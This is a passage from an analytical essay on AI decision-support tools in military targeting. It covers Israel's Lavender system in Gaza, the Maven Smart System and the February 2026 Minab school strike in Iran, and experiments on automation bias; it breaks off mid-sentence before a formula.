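The IDF's procedures allow attacks on members of an organised armed group and on people who directly participate in hostilities. A Lavender score instead measures how closely a person's data resemble those of the people in the training set. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the set included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If so, someone might score highly only because they used a phone much as a rescue worker does.

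Another source asked whether a former member of Hamas, or an unpaid helper, counted as an operative. That is partly a legal question, and making the program more accurate would not settle it. Somebody answered it, perhaps without noticing, by choosing whose data to include. Anna Greipl's *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) argues that a tool's output can influence how officers classify people even when it has no formal effect on those people's legal status. One reason is that users overlook the difference between statistical and legal reasoning. The IDF's point that Lavender does not confirm anyone as a target is therefore only a partial defence.

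Stop Killer Robots accepts that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, but criticises the ranking of Gaza's population as potential targets, citing the presumption that people are civilians in cases of doubt. The presumption cannot require certainty, or almost no attack would be lawful, but it applies together with the duty to verify targets. A score may justify an inquiry or serve as evidence alongside, for example, a recent sighting of the person with a weapon, but it cannot establish by itself that someone is a lawful target. The army already holds the raw intelligence behind the score, and reading it is an obvious and usually feasible check, though the officers said that nobody required them to do so.

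The IDF's written rules support this conclusion, since they forbid analysts from relying solely on a person's inclusion in Lavender. If the officers' account is true, they broke those rules as well as the law.

The best defence of the reported 20-second checks is that the army lacked the staff for longer ones. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but 37,000 hours at an hour each, which would keep 100 analysts busy for about 46 eight-hour days. That is a real burden in a war, but the army could have attacked fewer people while the checks continued. It also created much of the time pressure itself by choosing to pursue thousands of junior militants, many of whom were at home with their families and not fighting.

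### Relying on a sample

The senior officer who described the 20-second reviews trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". That trust is not foolish, because the tool could spare civilians if analysts under such strain were wrong more often than Lavender. To show that they were, the IDF would have to compare Lavender's errors with those of analysts working without it, but neither the IDF nor the officers offered such a comparison.

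A sample of several hundred names was large enough to estimate accuracy. If analysts check 400 names at random and 90 per cent are right, the margin of sampling error is only about three percentage points. But the sample may not have resembled the later lists, because the threshold changed, most of Gaza's people fled their homes, and phones changed hands. The checkers may also have used the same loose definition of "operative" as the people who chose the training data, and so counted civil defence workers as correct results.

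Even a sound error rate is only an average across the list. The officers knew that mistakes usually arose because a militant had given his phone to a son or brother, or because a resident had the same name and nickname as a militant. A man whose phone recently belonged to someone else is much more likely than others on the list to be there by mistake. An officer who was already listening to a voice to check that it was male could have spent a few more minutes finding out whose it was. A good sample may help a commander decide which names need the most checking, but it does not justify skipping a check that would catch a known kind of error.

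An officer who approves names knowing that about one in ten is wrong, and that a feasible check might catch the errors, is making more than an honest mistake. Where courts treat recklessness as enough for a war crime, that knowledge could help establish guilt. A prosecutor would still have to prove what that officer knew about the specific attack.

### Who owed which duties

The people who chose the training data and the threshold had to use a lawful definition of a fighter, remove civilians from the examples of militants, and measure the errors again whenever the threshold changed. They also had to tell users what a score did and did not mean. A single change to the threshold could put thousands of people on the list, so it deserved more scrutiny than any one strike. Wolf's argument that the duty to verify covers the choice of features and methods applies directly to these decisions. These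 people reportedly worked within the military, so they are easier to describe as planning attacks than an outside supplier's engineers would be.

The officers who approved names had a duty to look for evidence that each nomination was wrong, and to refuse it or refer it upwards if they could not check. The senior officer admitted to having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Such officers bear some blame because they knew about the errors. But they deserve less than those who designed the procedure, since the army had reportedly told them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. Another officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking software on personal initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. That officer had far more freedom and therefore bears more responsibility.

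Commanders who set the review times and casualty limits had the heaviest duties, because their decisions determined what everyone below them could do. They had to allow enough time for real verification and make sure somebody weighed the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage of each attack. According to the officers, the limit for junior militants applied regardless of the target's rank, importance or age. At one point it fell from 15 civilian deaths to five before rising again. When the target was a senior commander, the army sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths.

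A numerical limit on expected civilian deaths is not always unlawful. Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, said the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. That limit restrained strikes because exceeding it required approval from someone more senior. In Gaza, the limit reportedly allowed officers to approve strikes without weighing civilian deaths below it. The IDF denies this and says its procedures forbid strikes on a category of targets without individual assessment.

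False nominations make high limits on civilian deaths more harmful. One officer gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. If the army bombed ten such houses, killing everyone inside, and had the wrong man in one of them, it would kill nine militants and 101 civilians. With 20 civilians in each house, it would kill nine militants and 201 civilians. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what happened. A commander assessing proportionality should therefore also allow for the chance that the strike will bring no military advantage.

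Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when an army produces targets by the thousand, examining attacks one at a time reveals almost nothing about the result. He is right that a reviewer who opens one file may find it in order and never learn that the threshold was lowered the day before. His larger claim, that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI, is harder to establish, because the army bombed more than a thousand "power targets" in the first five days, before it had approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists.

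Pressure from political leaders can also make checking impossible. Ben Daniel cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 strikes, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu, according to the account, replied, "I don't care about targets."

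## The Minab school strike and the Maven Smart System

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and an American military database still listed the school building as a naval facility. US forces were planning strikes with a decision-support tool called the Maven Smart System, so people quickly suspected that AI was to blame.

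Researchers have satellite images of the site and a video of a Tomahawk missile diving into the compound. Evidence about what happened inside the US military is weaker. It comes mostly from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late September 2026.

### What Maven does

The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a program that merges many kinds of intelligence on a single map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

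A Maven user can run a strike from start to finish on one screen, where staff previously needed eight or nine separate systems. Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst is supposed to check the label. When the user selects a target, the software lists the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, ranked by time, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result. Maven also uses large language models to summarise documents and find patterns in thousands of detections. The language models were Anthropic's Claude models, which the Pentagon has been trying to replace since a dispute with the company.

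Maven saves a lot of labour. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers with Maven matched a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but gives no figures on accuracy. An army can use the time it saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

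In Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have managed before. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

It is less clear how many of these targets the software proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, although Maven itself can suggest targets. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select or remove targets independently. The public evidence supports only the claim that Maven helped staff process more than 1,000 strikes.

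A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, though planners had chosen many of the targets long before, so this interval doesn't show how long anyone had to assess each one. At the same error rate, more strikes lead to more mistakes. If one in every 200 entries on a target list is out of date, a force that strikes 1,000 targets will hit five wrong ones on average, while a force that strikes 100 will probably hit one or none. An army that uses software to strike ten times faster therefore has to cut its error rate to a tenth to keep the number of mistakes the same.

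### How the school stayed in the target database

The site was once military. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in the same compound. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026) writes that the wall separating them was built between February and September 2016. The school also gained its own entrance. The New York Times (2026) reported that the building had not always been a school and that it was unclear when the school opened.

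By 2026 anyone could have found the school online. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, traced years of the school's public activity online. The school's website showed girls in uniform.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, oversees the official database that US forces use to develop targets. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, writes that an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Central Command officers later used the DIA's outdated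 data to create the coordinates for the strike.

The agency had known about such problems for years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, criticised the database in 2020, and the automated system meant to replace it is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about these flaws, a DIA spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of its analysts without addressing the flaws directly.

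The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019 and should have shown the wall, built about three years earlier. Newer images alone might therefore not have saved the school. Someone would also have needed to compare them with the older ones and ask why part of a naval base had a separate entrance.

Reviewers should have had several chances to question the target. Albergotti, whose sources include former military officials, explains that the base would have been a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance from a list that military lawyers scrutinise. People would also have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they could request a computer comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. American doctrine also provides for target vetting,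 an optional further check of the underlying intelligence. It is unclear whether Central Command vetted the site, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign.

In July, three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, for "expediency". The warnings were alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, which may or may not have been Maven. Analysts had been unable to update all the information before the attack began. One source said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened because the information was so obviously old, according to The New Arab's account of CNN's report.

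The missiles hit between 10.30 and 11.30 on a Saturday morning, which is a school day in Iran. According to the UN investigators' account in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the first missile struck the lower floor, children moved upstairs, and shortly afterwards a second missile struck the upper floor and killed many of them. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had also hit 12 other structures in the IRGC compound.

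Nobody has published a final count of the dead, and reported totals range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Amnesty's total is also 156. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives a figure of at least 175. The New Arab attributes a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, 182 in total, to Iranian state media, but Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report, gives 168 as the state media's figure for all the dead.

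### Did AI cause the mistake?

Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying in March that analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site that people had listed long before. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can.

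In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary, lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The title is exaggerated, since AI is only one of the four. Staff had reportedly relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours.

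These accounts are compatible. People put the wrong label in the database and left it there, as Albergotti's sources said, and overreliance on AI could help explain why nobody caught the error before the strike. If officers expected Maven to warn them about stale data, they had less reason to check its age themselves. A map that combines 179 sources could encourage that expectation, because a symbol based on a ten-year-old entry may look just like one based on yesterday's drone footage.

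Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the mistake is only partly convincing. Software that searched the internet could have found the school's website, but software that relied on the official database without checking it would have repeated the error. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that if forces did use Maven for this strike, they did not adequately verify their classification of the building, because false data could have made the tool's output wrong.

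Palantir can argue that a supplier is not responsible for the underlying data. That defence is reasonable for the wrong label, since the government owned the database containing it and the tool that contained the 2019 note. The defence is weaker for how Maven presents data, because whoever designs the screen decides whether old entries look different from new ones. By September, Palantir and the military had upgraded Maven to flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, so such a feature was evidently possible. A fair judgement of Palantir would depend on whether the military had asked for the feature earlier and what the company had told users about its absence.

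### Which failures needed AI?

The table assigns each reported failure to one of Boulanin and Lewis's three objects of reliance.

| Failure | Object of reliance | Could it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool with the 2019 note had no link to the target database | Technical aspects | Yes |
| Maven apparently did not flag that the entry was out of date | Technical aspects | No, but staff without Maven could also have missed it |
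| Analysts reviewed the building several times and left the entry unchanged | Other people's conduct | Yes |
| Officials reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence | Other people's conduct | Yes |
| Staff reportedly relied too much on AI | Other people's conduct | No |
| The replacement database was years late, and vetting was optional | State policies and processes | Yes |
| The Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff | State policies and processes | Yes |
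| Commanders attacked over 1,000 targets in a day | State policies and processes | Probably not on that scale |

Most of these failures could have happened without AI. The cuts to civilian-protection staff followed a political decision. In 2022, under Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and in 2023 Congress wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. Kumar reports that Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, abolished the "civilian environment teams" and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that 90 per cent of the teams working to reduce civilian harm were gone.

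No public evidence proves that those teams would have found the school. But someone whose job was to locate civilians rather than targets would have had good reason to search for schools near the base. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

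If CSIS's tenfold figure is right, US forces might have struck about 100 targets on the first day without Maven. The Minab base could still have been among them, because the IRGC's navy was one of the main American targets, but a shorter list would have left more time for each target. The mistake could probably have happened without AI, but the pace AI allowed may well have made it harder to catch.

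Lack of time is a poor excuse here, because the base was not going to move and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. Checking 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 100 analysts ten hours. Some checks take much longer, but finding a school with its own website does not.

As in the furniture workshop example, testing only the final approval could easily miss all this, because even a commander who read the whole target file would have seen the site described as a naval facility.

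### The UN mission's finding

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission in 2022 to investigate repression in Iran. The mission also examined two strikes on 28 February. On 17 September 2026 it reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack in Minab. It reached the same conclusion about a strike that killed 22 people at a sports centre in Lamerd. US Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

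The mission established that a Tomahawk had hit the school, and no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. It concluded from the pattern of damage that the school building was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or damage from a hit on the base. It found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that failing to update the intelligence and to confirm that the building was a military objective went beyond negligence.

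The UN mission wrote that the United States directed the strikes at the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The mission called this recklessness, which it treated as a form of acting "wilfully" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The planners intended to hit the building, but the mission did not have to show that they knew it was a school, so its finding is compatible with an honest belief that the building was military.

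AsiaOne reports that, according to the mission, the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This fits poorly with the accounts of Albergotti's and CNN's sources, who described a fixed base that was in the database because of old information. Both could be true if a report about the commander raised the priority of a site already on the list. In that case, the planners also failed to check a recent report, and better links between databases would not have solved that problem.

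The mission's finding is not legally binding, and its standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than a criminal court would require. The mission wrote to the US government three times and got no reply, so it had no official US account of who knew what.

The US government has never formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran and later suggested Iran might have Tomahawks. Hegseth and other officials said the United States would not deliberately target a school. CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* reported a preliminary American assessment that US forces were "likely" responsible but had not hit the school intentionally. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. After the UN report, the White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense",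 and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. As reported by Gulf News, neither response addressed whether anyone had verified the target.

The military seems to have known more than it admitted. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site (reconstruction printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A general from outside the chain of command led the formal inquiry. It began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The findings remained secret even after members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

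### Can failing to check amount to intent?

Lawyers who have written about the strike largely agree that the United States breached the duty to take precautions. *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes a breach as almost certain. Over 100 American experts in international law said in April that the strike probably violated humanitarian law. But a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, which also requires a guilty state of mind.

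People who attack a school by mistake are negligent if they should have known the risk but did not, and reckless if they knew of a serious risk and went ahead without justification. The debate is about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, holds that the strike would be the crime of attacking civilians only if someone intentionally directed it at them with the required degree of knowledge. The Opinio Juris post goes further, doubting that a good-faith mistake about the building violated even the principle of distinction. It accepts that a court could call the attack indiscriminate, but notes that lawyers usually use this term when attackers do not care what they hit.

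American military law takes a similarly narrow view, in which "willfully" generally means deliberately. The United States applied this view after its aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people. Military investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but the military concluded that the violations were not war crimes because that label is typically reserved for intentional acts. Some of the people involved received minor discipline.

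Kumar argues for the broader view, which includes recklessness. The Yugoslavia tribunal took this view in the Galić case in 2003, and the ICRC's study of customary law also includes recklessness. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of someone who shells a town without wanting to kill civilians but takes a high and unjustifiable risk of killing them.

*Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021), a law journal article, questions whether this view deserves its wide acceptance. Even some supporters of stronger accountability treat the law as unfinished. Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan argue in *“Mistakes” in War* (2024) that supposed mistakes often result from predictable failures in the system, but they list legal responsibility for recklessness among their proposed reforms.

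The broader view is more persuasive, mainly because under the narrow one only people who knew that a building was a school could be guilty, so an officer could avoid guilt by never checking. The opposing worry is that soldiers will hide errors if honest mistakes can lead to prison. A court can largely address this by requiring proof that the accused was aware of a serious risk, which excludes people who were merely careless.

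Such awareness is hard to prove, but a failure to verify can be evidence of it. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, published by the Asser Institute, a Dutch research centre, argues that the failure in Minab was so apparent, and its result so foreseeable, that those responsible could hardly deny accepting the risk. That conclusion is stronger than the public evidence supports. An officer who received the mislabelled file without a warning may have been unaware of the danger. The warnings that CNN reported would be much stronger evidence against anyone who read them and chose not to act.

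Even with those warnings, an official who approves many targets can be nearly certain of hitting civilians somewhere without knowing of a substantial risk at any particular place. Suppose an official approves 300 entries marked as old, and experience shows that about one in a hundred such entries is now a civilian site. The risk for any single target is only 1 per cent, which a defence lawyer could call small. But the probability that at least one of the 300 is civilian is about 95 per cent, and it rises with the number of targets. The law on attacks mostly examines one attack at a time. A court that did the same here would miss the most blameworthy act, which was approving the whole batch unchecked.

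The relevant knowledge was also split between people. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note knew that the site had changed but may have had no part in planning the strike. Officials who ignored the alerts knew that some data were old but may have known nothing about Minab. The mission could combine this knowledge and conclude that "the US" was reckless, but a criminal court must base a conviction on what the individual defendant knew. Human Rights Watch (2026) therefore asked investigators to establish what those responsible knew or should have known about the school, and noted that the state owes full reparation for violations in any case.

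A prosecution in the United States would face a further obstacle because the country's military code contains no specific war crimes. Prosecutors would have to use ordinary offences such as murder or involuntary manslaughter, which are poorly suited to mistaken strikes. The Pentagon's formal inquiry is an administrative process that establishes facts and recommends further action.

### What Central Command has changed

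Central Command has since tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets and updating information about them before it authorises strikes. It also uses more public sources to learn about civilian activity nearby. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts determine whether a building is in civilian or military use.

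These are sensible changes. Some targeting experts also want software to compare the target list with public services such as Google Maps. This check might well have found the school, and it would take little effort. It would be less useful for places that no map shows, such as a warehouse where displaced families are sleeping. An enemy could also give a real base a false label on the map, so a person should investigate any match before removing the target from the list.

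More alerts will help only if people have to act on them. According to CNN's sources, officials already had warnings about old intelligence and disregarded them. A stronger rule would block a strike on any flagged target until a named officer had recorded why the information was still reliable. This would slow some attacks, and commanders would need a way to override the block in an emergency. But it would make ignoring an alert a deliberate decision by an identifiable person, and help investigators establish who knew about the risk.

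The strike did not slow the adoption of Maven. Nine days later, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a "program of record", which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. The Pentagon then asked Congress for $2.3 billion in 2027 funding for Maven and a related system. Maven still cannot correct the official target database, so a person has to correct each wrong entry it finds.

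## Experiments on how people use machine advice

The Patriot crew accepted a wrong symbol, Israeli officers reportedly approved each of Lavender's names after about 20 seconds, and American staff may have expected Maven to warn them about old data. These incidents had too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of trusting a machine. In an experiment, researchers can control whether the advice is good or bad and count how often people follow each kind.

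### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, as the Patriot crew did, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Staff risk an error of omission if they expect a tool to flag old data. Most of the results below concern errors of commission.

The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's sound advice in favour of one's own judgement, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

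Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is correct and overriding it when it is wrong. Its two measures are the share of correct advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they override. Suppose a tool makes 100 target nominations, of which 90 are correct. An analyst who accepts them all follows 100 per cent of the correct advice and overrides none of the wrong advice. A second analyst accepts 80 of the 90 correct nominations and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones, so the two rates are 89 and 80 per cent. The first analyst makes slightly more correct decisions, 90 compared with 88, but accepts ten false targets, while the second accepts two.

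*Interacting with fallible AI*, a 2025 experiment, also had people first do the task without advice. This let the researchers measure how much correct advice improved each person's answers and how much wrong advice worsened them.

### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds, in each of which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

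After most answers, participants received advice and could change their minds. The researchers described the adviser, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. They randomized whether the advice was correct, so it was wrong about half the time regardless of the description.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance was 25 per cent for people with moderate scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

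The differences are modest, and few people were at the top of the scale, since only 25 participants answered both questions on AI knowledge correctly. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because half of the advice was right. The share of changes that corrected an error is therefore more useful. Among people who did badly in the practice rounds, about half of the relevant changes corrected an error for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped these people tell good advice from bad.

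### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide, and counted only cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

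Of all the cases in which the AI disagreed, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent and the public in 45.1 per cent, which is not a significant difference. These are shares of all disagreements, so they are not the two rates defined above. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

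The cadets therefore overrode roughly 92 per cent of the wrong advice, but they seem to have made poor use of the correct advice. They followed wrong advice 20 times, a rate of 8.3 per cent, so the advice was wrong in about 240 cases. It was correct in the other 275 or so of the 516 cases, and the cadets rejected it in 229 of those, or about 83 per cent.

The cadets' apparently severe algorithm aversion does not show that they would ignore a tool that was usually right. They were choosing between two answers and the advice was wrong half the time, so a cadet who ignored all of it would have lost nothing on average. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine.

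Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, although they say they cannot prove it. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and took the test three years later. Adjusting for practice scores and AI background did not remove the difference between the groups, and neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something about the cadets other than their knowledge of AI may therefore explain the difference.

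The cadets also responded to how much testing they were told the adviser had undergone. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still undergoing testing. The matched public hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The cadets' response would be sensible if the description were true, but here the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. A false test report can mislead an officer who considers it more easily than one who never reads it, so the duty to test honestly cannot fall on the officer.

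### Advice that nobody can check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much worse results from a simulation of drone strikes. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds apiece, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change it. Participants, who had been reminded that mistakes could kill children, then decided whether to fire a missile.

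In a first experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In a second experiment, held online with 423 people, they reversed it in 67 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. A humanlike appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their minds 65 per cent of the time even when a plain machine gave its answers in a text box.

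The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. This probably explains much of the difference in results, although the studies also used different people and machines. A target nomination can resemble either task. An analyst who receives the images behind the nomination is more like the cadets, while one who sees only a score has nothing to check it against.

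People who cannot remember an answer may reasonably defer to a computer because they think it can, and Holbrook's participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves. But they had no evidence of its accuracy, and it had introduced itself as fallible. When the robot agreed with them, their confidence also rose by about 16 percentage points, although it agreed at random and so gave them no evidence that they were right.

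### What helps people reject bad advice?

One proposal is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 study in which people compared faces, cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance. In the study itself, performance fell steeply when the AI was wrong. However, Holbrook's participants also decided first, and most still changed their answers when the machine disagreed. Deciding first probably helps more when people can recheck the evidence after a disagreement.

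Explanations have a mixed record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that demand too much mental effort, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think reduced overtrust. Such measures include delaying the advice or showing it only on request. A military headquarters could try both, but findings from meal planning may not apply to choosing targets.

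Shorter time limits make people rely more on the machine. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a 2025 study, participants changed their decisions in 17.7 per cent of trials under high time pressure and 14.8 per cent under low pressure, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The extra reliance came with gains in accuracy because the aid was good enough to be worth following. A commander who shortens the time for reviewing nominations is therefore choosing to rely more on the tool, and needs to know its error rate first.

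*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, found that software that pointed out possible targets did not improve performance when participants were alert. When they were tired, the software helped them detect threats as well as before, but they became more confident in their false alarms. Asking tired analysts how sure they are may therefore be a poor safeguard.

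Improving the tool can also make its remaining errors harder to catch. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A better tool may still cause fewer errors in total, but an army cannot assume that analysts who caught many mistakes in an early version will catch the rare ones in a later version.

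### Moral advice from a robot

The experiments described so far tested factual judgements, but a tool could also influence how a commander values lives. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had spent three months of a course working with either a robot or a human assistant on tasks such as validating targets. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. They chose once alone, once after the assistant recommended minimising total deaths at the civilians' expense, and once after it recommended protecting civilians.

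After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human, so the robot was about as influential as the person. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite recommendation. However, Tossell and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway.

These results are a reason for caution about software that offers recommendations on whether civilian deaths would be excessive. Lewis and Sweeney argue that a person must make that assessment consciously. A commander who reads the program's answer first may find this difficult. A state could therefore have commanders write down their own assessment of proportionality before they see any recommendation.

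### Measuring the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to measure how much a person contributes to a decision made with a machine. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), they base their measure on entropy, the amount of uncertainty about something, counted in bits. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit, while an action that is certain has an entropy of 0.

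For a tool that gives one of two answers, the formula in Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, is:

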